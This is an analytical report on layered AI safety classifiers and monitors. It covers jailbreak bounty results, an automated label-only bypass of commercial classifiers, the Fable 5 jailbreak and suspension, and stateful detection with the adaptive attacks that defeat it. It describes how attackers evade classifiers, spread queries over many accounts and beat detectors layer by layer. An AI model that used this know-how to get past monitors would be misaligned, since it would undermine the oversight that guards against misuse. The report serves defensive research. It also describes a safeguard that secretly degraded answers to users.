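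*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on Opus 5, a probe checks every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges both the request and the reply. Cybersecurity flags lead to a fallback to Opus 4.8, though less often than on Fable 5. If the fallback depends on the second model's judgment, an attacker can't use it to determine the probe's verdict.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

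Google's experience with probes points to a problem with all these measurements. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the company's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people defending computer systems and somewhat resemble everyday programming questions. The team found probes cost-effective but "fragile to distribution shifts", meaning that they can fail when inputs differ from their training data.

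Traffic can shift away from the probe's training data innocently, for example when users begin to paste in longer documents, or because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs unlike that data. A developer's test set consists of harmful requests people have already written, often to get past a different system, so recall on that set may be a poor predictor of recall on requests an attacker would write after seeing the current system's verdicts.

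In the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol's results differ widely between two tests of severe biological requests. Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time in a test drawn from artificial examples, red-teaming and real traffic, but resisted only 10.3% of attacks in the other. Those attacks were written by AI models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra resisted 98.2% of the same attacks, but they weren't aimed at Astra, and its training had included attacks from some of the same attacker models. OpenAI kept one attacker model out of that training, and that model wrote half of the test prompts. These figures are for the models' own refusals, but a classifier's recall can also depend on the choice of test.

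Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5 have a similar limit. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tests, and noted that the tests involved no attempts to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers detect undisguised hacking.

Even if recall stayed the same under attack, repeated attempts would weaken it. Suppose a first-stage classifier flags 96% of the ways an attacker might word a harmful request, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is

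1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87.

The attacker needs 25 attempts on average, though someone who learns from each verdict may need fewer. The classifier would flag 24 of the 25, and each flag gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker before an attempt gets through.

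## Red-teaming, outside tests and the Fable 5 suspension

An attacker who learns from each verdict tests a system harder than any fixed set of attacks. Anthropic therefore worked with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding flaws, to offer rewards to people who could break the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare.

### Rewards for breaking the classifiers

Participants got access to a guarded model and a set of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had to find a single strategy that got detailed answers to all eight. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

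To grade the answers, Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer the same questions and listed the key details in its replies. An answer passed if it earned at least half that model's score. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if its answers passed on more than five of the eight questions.

The table gives the results, with a 95% interval for each rate. I​t takes only the two counts to calculate.

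| System | Main model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

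The intervals assume that vulnerabilities are found independently and at a steady average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If a campaign finds λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance of finding at most one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). The first chance is 2.5% when λ is 5.57, and the second is 2.5% when λ is 0.025. A single discovery is therefore compatible with any average between those values. Dividing both by 198,000 queries gives a range of 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries.

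The last three systems can't be ranked with any confidence. If the production system, in the bottom row, were as easy to break as the cascade above it, 198,000 queries would uncover 1.74 vulnerabilities on average, and a campaign of that size would find one or none 48% of the time. The evidence that the newer systems improved on the oldest is better. Together, the last three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems had the same true rate, the oldest would account for 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities found only about 4.5% of the time.

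Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems by replacing four of the eight questions, supplying sample questions with their grading criteria, and moving more of the reward money to strategies that worked on every question. Some of these changes would help attackers, while others might discourage people from submitting a partial success.

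Discovery times are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of any system. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than the only discovery in a smaller campaign, even if the two systems are equally strong.

No participant found a strategy that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, so the programme evidently hadn't found the strongest attack available.

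These counts are all for whole systems, so they don't show whether a successful attack got past the first stage or reached the second and evaded that too. Some attacks may not have needed to evade either stage, since Anthropic found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could also let harmful requests through.

### Automated search with label-only access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated search got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, seeing only whether the classifier flagged each query. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost about $210 against OpenAI's. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that the search hadn't used.

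Those prices leave out most of an ordinary attacker's costs, because the researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. On a standard account, repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. If the classifiers had flagged only one query in a hundred, and each account had been banned after seven flags, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would have used up more than 900 accounts.

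The method also took months to develop. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the UK AI Security Institute's help. The Institute notes that Anthropic's classifiers are designed to resist less skilled people, who may have smaller budgets, so this attack doesn't show that the classifiers fail at that task. But someone who obtained working software could skip the development work and repeat the search for a few hundred dollars, so the Institute withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details.

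Both companies developed countermeasures after the Institute told them about the attack. The Institute doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough, and recommends monitoring that looks for patterns across many requests.

Additional layers help less if an attacker can work on each one separately. In *STACK*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) defeated a series of safeguards one layer at a time and succeeded in 71% of catastrophic misuse scenarios, where conventional attacks had never succeeded. If each of two independent layers lets through one attempt in 1,000, an attacker needs about a million attempts on average to beat both at once, but only about 2,000 to beat them separately.

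### Four models under the same attacks

Anthropic's campaigns and the Institute's search concern the best-defended services. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, offers a broader comparison of models from four developers. The researchers tested them with 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public attack techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

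The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues started with eight requests per domain and dropped attacks that failed on more than half. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Anthropic uses a different standard, so the counts aren't comparable.

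| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a 2026 announcement from FAR.AI, estimates the price for Grok at as low as $24 for cyber threats alone. These estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would spend.

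The differences between models are far too large to be chance. But Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to its target's responses, such as the UK Institute's search, so even the zeros don't show how well a classifier withstands probing. They say adaptive methods can be especially effective against the strongest targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

The automated grading was also strict. Compared with human graders, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks and counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successful. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The grading was similar across models, so these errors should affect the totals more than the ranking.

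Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. Getting past safeguards can make a model's answers worse. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research that found this effect disappearing as models become more capable.

They attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. That is plausible, but the test compared complete services, so it couldn't show how much each layer contributed. It also used only harmful requests, so it didn't penalize services for refusing harmless ones. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic's classifier was still blocking almost all biology queries. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August.

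In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported only a weak relationship between a model's capabilities and its resistance to jailbreaks. Every system had eventually failed, but the time needed to break some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

Later evidence shows that the zeros weren't permanent guarantees. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards in a single attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be about 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single success falls far short of a universal jailbreak.

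### Safety judges on different tasks

Tests of whole services can't show how well a fast classifier performs by itself. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight models that developers can use to screen inputs, including Jev, the fast commercial model in Kisielewicz and colleagues' study of web attacks. Robustness depended on the task. One group of attacks never got a harmful request past Jev but made it miss 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged.

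Training a model specifically for safety didn't guarantee robustness either. One attack made Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously caught.

In one test, an attack got Jev to pass 7 of 79 harmful requests that it had flagged. Jev's confidence was low on all seven, so a cascade that escalates uncertain cases would have sent them to a stronger check. Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language models, but this is less of a problem if the classifier only escalates requests rather than blocking them.

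However, an automated search ran about eight times faster against Jev than against the language models, because Jev answered in 0.7 seconds and they took between 4 and 24. Out of 50 requests, the search got 11 past GPT-6 Astra and only five past Jev, though Li and colleagues note that chance could explain the gap.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The most consequential bypass so far involved Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity.

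According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June.

The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that this included the company's own staff who weren't US citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced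 AI.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company trained the classifier to stop this technique, so, as with the retrained spam and phishing filters, the 99% figure doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

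### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because it gave attackers nothing that other models couldn't provide. In its tests, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit demonstration could do so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the technique only got through requests in the safety margin, which the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless.

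Anthropic's own rules make the exploit code harder to dismiss. In a later post, the company divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as low-risk, and exploit development as high-risk, which Fable 5 should block. A simple demonstration may be far from a usable attack, but it is closer to exploit development than to routine debugging.

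Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass technique, because a few examples can't show everything it makes possible. It might also have helped someone find flaws that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe a test of this.

The government's public statements don't settle how dangerous the bypass was. In Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he doesn't address the danger. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considers both extraordinarily strong. AI Frontiers calls the bypass an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak",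 but argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

With no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

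- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is that a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated highly, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

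If Anthropic is right about what other models can do, the Amazon bypass would also rate CJS-0 by this standard. The dispute would then be about which tools count as widely available and who tests them, and a developer has an interest in both answers. The draft offers some protection against lenient ratings because reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists, but can't lower it.

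The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, continued this work in November 2026 by proposing its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one used for software flaws. It grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

### Whether one classifier was the point of failure

Anthropic describes its classifiers as one layer among several, alongside access controls, the main model's safety training and later monitoring. If a classifier misses a clearly dangerous request, the other layers should still apply. But Anthropic would prefer to allow most requests in the safety margin, so it has little reason to train the main model to refuse them. If the classifiers let one through, probably nothing else will stop the model from answering.

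If the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, only this extra precaution depended on the classifiers alone. If it was more serious, Fable 5's training also failed, since the model wrote the exploit code. Either way, blocking the request might not have changed the outcome much, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities, although its own safeguards might have intervened.

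The episode is weak evidence about first-stage classifiers in particular. Anthropic hasn't said whether a first stage allowed the requests or a second stage reviewed and allowed them. It also hasn't said how many queries the Amazon researchers made, so they may have succeeded without systematically probing the boundary.

Access to the service was the clearest single point of failure. After one reported bypass of Fable 5, all users lost access to two models, including Mythos 5, which its partners had been using with fewer safeguards from the start. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A reliable nationality check would have kept the models available to US citizens even before Anthropic fixed the classifier.

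## Tests of defences against repeated probing

The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned still evaluates each exchange separately. An attacker who probes a classifier sends many related requests, so the UK AI Security Institute recommended monitoring for patterns across them. Researchers had already tested this approach, called stateful detection, on image classifiers.

### Recognising near-copies of earlier queries

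Attacks such as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a detector based on this difference. A neural network turns each query into a list of 256 numbers, trained so that a picture and a rotated or brightened copy get similar lists, and the detector stores the lists for each account. For each new picture, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If their average distance from the new picture is too small, the operator bans the account.

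The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a random stream of CIFAR-10 photographs. The Boundary Attack then needed an average of 14,720 queries and 288 accounts to produce one evasive picture. NES, an attack that estimates a direction from many nearby queries, needed 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts. Both attacks led to about one ban for every 51 queries. The detector can hardly ban an account sooner, because it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison.

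Attackers who know about the detector can disguise their queries, for example by changing the brightness, so that the queries look less alike but still tend to get the same label. The best disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose. Using this disguise, NES succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts per evasive picture. An attacker with only one account could instead wait for the stored queries to expire each time a ban was near. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, 97 waits would take more than a year.

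In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) doubted that banning accounts would stop an attacker who can keep opening new ones. Their system, also called Blacklight, keeps one record of queries from all accounts and rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one.

To make the comparison fast, Blacklight reduces each picture to 50 short codes called hashes. It rounds the brightness values, then hashes every run of 20 consecutive values using a secret number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs. Blacklight sorts the hashes by size, keeps the top 50, and rejects the picture if more than 25 of them match those of an earlier picture. Changing one brightness value affects about 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so on average it changes less than one of the 50. Without the secret number, the attacker can't work out which hashes Blacklight keeps.

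In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. It rejected 62% to 95% of the queries in the Boundary Attack and at least 95% in every other attack. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. When the attacker kept opening accounts, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the 2019 detector.

### Attackers who learn from rejections

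These results did not hold against attackers who adapted. An attacker can learn from a rejection that a query was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) modified six attacks to use this information. The modified attacks move their queries further apart until the detector accepts enough of them, but keep them close enough for the answers to remain useful.

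The table shows five of the attacks against Blacklight, with the average number of queries in successful attempts. Square and SurFree search in random directions instead of estimating the best one. None of the five attacks ever succeeded in its unmodified version.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: queries | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
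| NES | Scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | Labels | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

Blacklight still made some attacks harder, such as HopSkipJump on ImageNet. But at the prices of commercial image services, the extra queries cost from under $1 to about $18 per picture. A stricter setting raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and each attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Adding another detector didn't stop the attacks either.

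Feng and colleagues also defeated the 2019 detector with only 2 to 21 accounts, even using unmodified attacks. The detector still banned an account about every 51 queries, but the newer attacks needed far fewer queries than earlier ones. Some were also easier because any wrong label counted as success.

There is less evidence about text. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0% on a classifier of film reviews. In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues' adaptive approach succeeded 78% of the time, changing a fifth of the words on average.

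A chatbot would be harder to protect this way, because its ordinary users also send near-copies. They rephrase questions, retry failed requests and run one template over thousands of documents. The low false positive rates came from collections of mostly unrelated pictures, so they don't carry over to such traffic. A long run of near-copies of a flagged request is better evidence of probing, since a user whose question the classifier wrongly flagged might rephrase it a few times but not hundreds.

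### How many accounts an attacker needs

A simpler defence counts each account's flags and bans it when it reaches a limit:

accounts needed = queries × share flagged ÷ flags allowed per account.

An attack with 500,000 queries, half of them flagged, against a service that allows 20 flags per account, needs

500,000 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 12,500 accounts.

At $7 each, the accounts would cost $87,500. That would stop most individuals, but the three laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had together used about 24,000 accounts. The number of accounts needed also falls quickly if the attacker triggers fewer flags. If 1% of queries are flagged, the same attack needs only 250 accounts, so attackers may be willing to send many more queries if that means fewer are flagged.

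The operator can't set the limit very low, because ordinary users trigger flags too. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests, an ordinary user reaches 20 flags after about 200 requests. The limit therefore has to apply to the final verdict. Anthropic's production system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, and at that rate the same user would reach 20 flags after about 40,000 requests. But then a request that the first stage flags and the second clears doesn't count against an attacker.

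Shared accounts complicate bans. A company may send thousands of employees' or customers' requests through one account, so the account collects flags quickly and a ban cuts off everyone who uses it. A flag limit that rises with traffic avoids this, but it lets an attacker inside a large account probe more before being banned.

Stolen accounts are a problem too, because they may cost the thief little and have years of normal use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials. Banning such an account locks out its owner as well as the thief.

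The operator can strengthen the same limit by linking accounts, for instance through payment details, and counting their flags together. If the attacker's accounts fall into linked groups of 50, and each group may have only 20 flags in total, the attack above needs 12,500 groups, or 625,000 accounts. This works only if the links are reliable, because otherwise the operator would punish users for strangers' behaviour.

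### Checking a random sample of passed requests

Bans depend on flags, so they do nothing about an attacker who has already found a wording that passes. In a series system, the operator can look for such wordings by sending a random share s of the requests that the first stage passes to the second stage anyway. If the second stage has a recall of r2, the chance of catching at least one of n harmful requests that the first stage missed is

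1 − (1 − s × r2)^n.

With s = 1% and r2 = 0.9, each harmful request has a 0.9% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one of 200 such requests is 1 − 0.991^200 ≈ 84%.

Sampling detects a leak but barely reduces it. On average, the second stage catches 1.8 of the 200 requests. If the attacker needs only ten answers, the chance of catching even one request is about 9%. Sampling is useful against someone who exploits a weakness repeatedly, or against a trick that many people share, but not against someone who needs a single answer.

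The 84% figure also assumes that the second stage judges each request independently. If all 200 requests use the same disguise, the second stage may catch either all of those it checks or none. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the disguise, the chance of detection falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.99^200) ≈ 78%. Sampling will never reveal a disguise that gets past both stages.

Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, so sending a 1% sample of the rest to the second stage would add only about 17% to that stage's work. Reviewing the requests it flags may take more effort. Suppose the first stage passes 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A 1% sample would contain 100,000 requests, about one of them harmful. If the second stage has a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless requests along with the harmful one.

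The sample also lets the operator estimate how many requests the first stage misses on live traffic, which a fixed test set can't do. At s × r2 = 0.009, each confirmed catch represents about 111 missed requests. A few catches give only a rough estimate, but a sudden rise in catches would suggest that someone has found a way past the first stage.

### Alarms based on scores

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested two ways to detect trouble from the classifiers' scores. One compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set from normal traffic. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the two shares differ too much at any score. If 90% of normal scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones are, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage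 points.

This monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in Leong's experiment, and the 100-score version took about 40 requests on average to do so. The test was easy because the traffic switched from harmless requests to mostly harmful ones. An attacker who sends one request in a thousand can move the overall shares by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is far too little to notice among 100 scores. Monitoring each account separately would make the attacker's requests stand out more. False alarms were also 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

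The other method compares the main classifier's score with that of a second classifier that the attacker hasn't targeted. In one test, an attack had made 49 harmful prompts look safe to the main classifier. The second classifier, Llama Guard, flagged 37 of them, and the best alternative flagged 46. But when an attacker knew about both classifiers and could see inside them, both gave low scores to 11 of 20 prompts. Comparing scores also means running both classifiers on every request, which loses the saving from a series system.

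Leong found a fault that could disable a second stage. Some reasoning models reach their token limit before they give a verdict, and the monitoring software may then record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. An operator can avoid the problem by treating an empty reply as a failed check.

### Protecting the router

Routers that choose models by the difficulty of a request can also be attacked. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that existing attacks could make routers choose the wrong model, and that one router sent requests to the more expensive model nearly every time. Their defence is another classifier in front of the router. It pairs each new request with several ordinary ones, classifies each pair as the same kind or different kinds, and takes a majority vote.

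RerouteGuard detected all the existing attacks in its team's tests, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. That would be high for refusals but is acceptable for escalation. Detecting known attacks doesn't show how the guard would cope with someone who probes it, and Blacklight's early results looked just as good. The routers in these tests chose by difficulty, so the results may not apply to a safety router like Fable 5's.

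### Giving attackers less information

Operators can also make each query less informative. Hiding scores is the method with the best evidence. Tramèr and colleagues needed 50 to 100 times as many queries to copy simple models without scores. Attackers can still succeed without scores, as they did in the label-only attacks on images and malware.

McKenzie and colleagues' layer-by-layer attack becomes harder if the service hides which layer blocked a request. A generic refusal message may not hide this, because the time a refusal takes could still show whether a slow second stage ran.

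Random thresholds have a more mixed effect. Suppose a service picks a new threshold at random between 0.4 and 0.6 for every request. An edit that lowers a request's score from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces its chance of being flagged from 50% to 45%, and the attacker would have to send each version hundreds of times to detect the difference. But a request that scores 0.55, which a fixed threshold of 0.5 would stop, now passes a quarter of the time, so an attacker who needs only one answer can resend it until it passes.

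If a classifier's threshold varies at random, an attacker can resend the same request until it passes. The operator can prevent this by using a secret key to calculate the threshold from the request's text, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. The attacker can still try other wordings. Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to giving random labels to suspected attackers of image classifiers, since the attacker could succeed through a wrong label without changing the picture.

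Delaying a ban hides which query caused it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest banning accounts only at fixed points, such as when the number of queries reaches the next power of two. Each ban would then reveal at most 4.4 bits of information about the detector, but the attacker might need only half as many accounts. For an AI service, a delay also lets the attacker keep using the account to request harmful answers.

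### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Hiding a safeguard from attackers also hides it from everyone else. One example is the restriction that secretly weakened Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, which lists altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations and making small changes to its weights as ways to weaken the answers. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

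Hiding a safeguard could slow down probing. Suppose a hidden safeguard reduced the model's success rate on a set of tasks from 22.8% to 17.6%, the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on Agents' Last Exam. By a rough calculation, an attacker would have to run about 930 tasks with each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. With a visible notice, the attacker would know after one request. The attacker would need fewer tasks if the hidden safeguard weakened the answers more.

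Honest users would have just as much trouble noticing. An engineer whose request the classifier wrongly flagged might blame the model, or build on a poor answer without realising it, and would have no reason to complain or ask elsewhere. Critics told Fortune that a tool should either do what its user asks or say that it won't. Willison also objected to the restriction's purpose, which was to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

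Anthropic gave way a day after the launch and made the fallback visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason. These changes made the boundary easier to probe. But a service can tell users that a safeguard changed their answer, and which subject it concerns, without revealing the score or which layer acted. Honest users can then rephrase, appeal or use another service, while attackers have only the labels to work from.

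### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, namely those about biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. Attackers can still see the verdict on these requests, but they have to pay for it. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked 500-token request would cost half a cent. For the attack with 250,000 flagged queries, the charges would add up to $1,250, compared with $87,500 for the accounts.

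With 10,000-token requests, the charge would come to $25,000. So it mainly deters attackers who need long requests or have little money. Attackers who use stolen accounts leave the bill to the account's owner. When the classifier wrongly blocks a short question, the user loses very little, but still pays for the service's mistake. Anthropic gives no figures on whether attacks have fallen since it introduced the charge.

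### Keeping records for 30 days

Monitoring across requests requires storing them. Many business customers had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing after answering. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for Fable 5 and similar models from 9 June 2026, when the company began keeping requests and answers for 30 days. The document gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, which a system can't connect if it doesn't store requests. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that they can't change.

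The 30-day limit protects privacy, but it also helps a patient attacker. If someone spreads an attack evenly over a year, only about a twelfth of it is in the records at any time. The operator could keep a count of each account's flags for longer without keeping the conversations.

Many customers objected to the policy. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. In September, Anthropic announced a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated monitoring looks for patterns in recent traffic and warns the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic has no stored requests from them to compare.

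Warning the customer makes sense when someone has stolen its credentials, but is much less useful when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a plan that deals with that case more directly, using automated monitoring for patterns such as repeated probing and coordination between accounts. OpenAI would learn the type and severity of the suspected misuse, but not what the customer wrote, and could then decide whether to act against the account. Neither announcement gives a detection rate.

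In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic said that it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. It reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. This testing shows that breaking the safeguards is slow, but we can't tell whether it is slow enough because the announcement gives no figure for how long detection takes.

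### Verified access for professionals

Strict classifiers block a lot of legitimate work in security and biology. Besides offering Mythos 5 to selected partners, Anthropic lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version that kept the cybersecurity safeguards but removed those for biology and chemistry.

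Moving professionals to a separate service can make probing harder for everyone else. If most of the harmless requests near the boundary come from professionals, the operator can keep a wide safety margin for the public while wrongly blocking less work. How much this helps depends on how many professionals apply and qualify. Independent researchers and students may find it hard to prove that their work is legitimate, and those who can't would still face the strict classifier.

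Verified accounts also need closer monitoring than ordinary ones. Someone who steals one doesn't have to find the decision boundary, because the safeguards they would otherwise need to evade are off.
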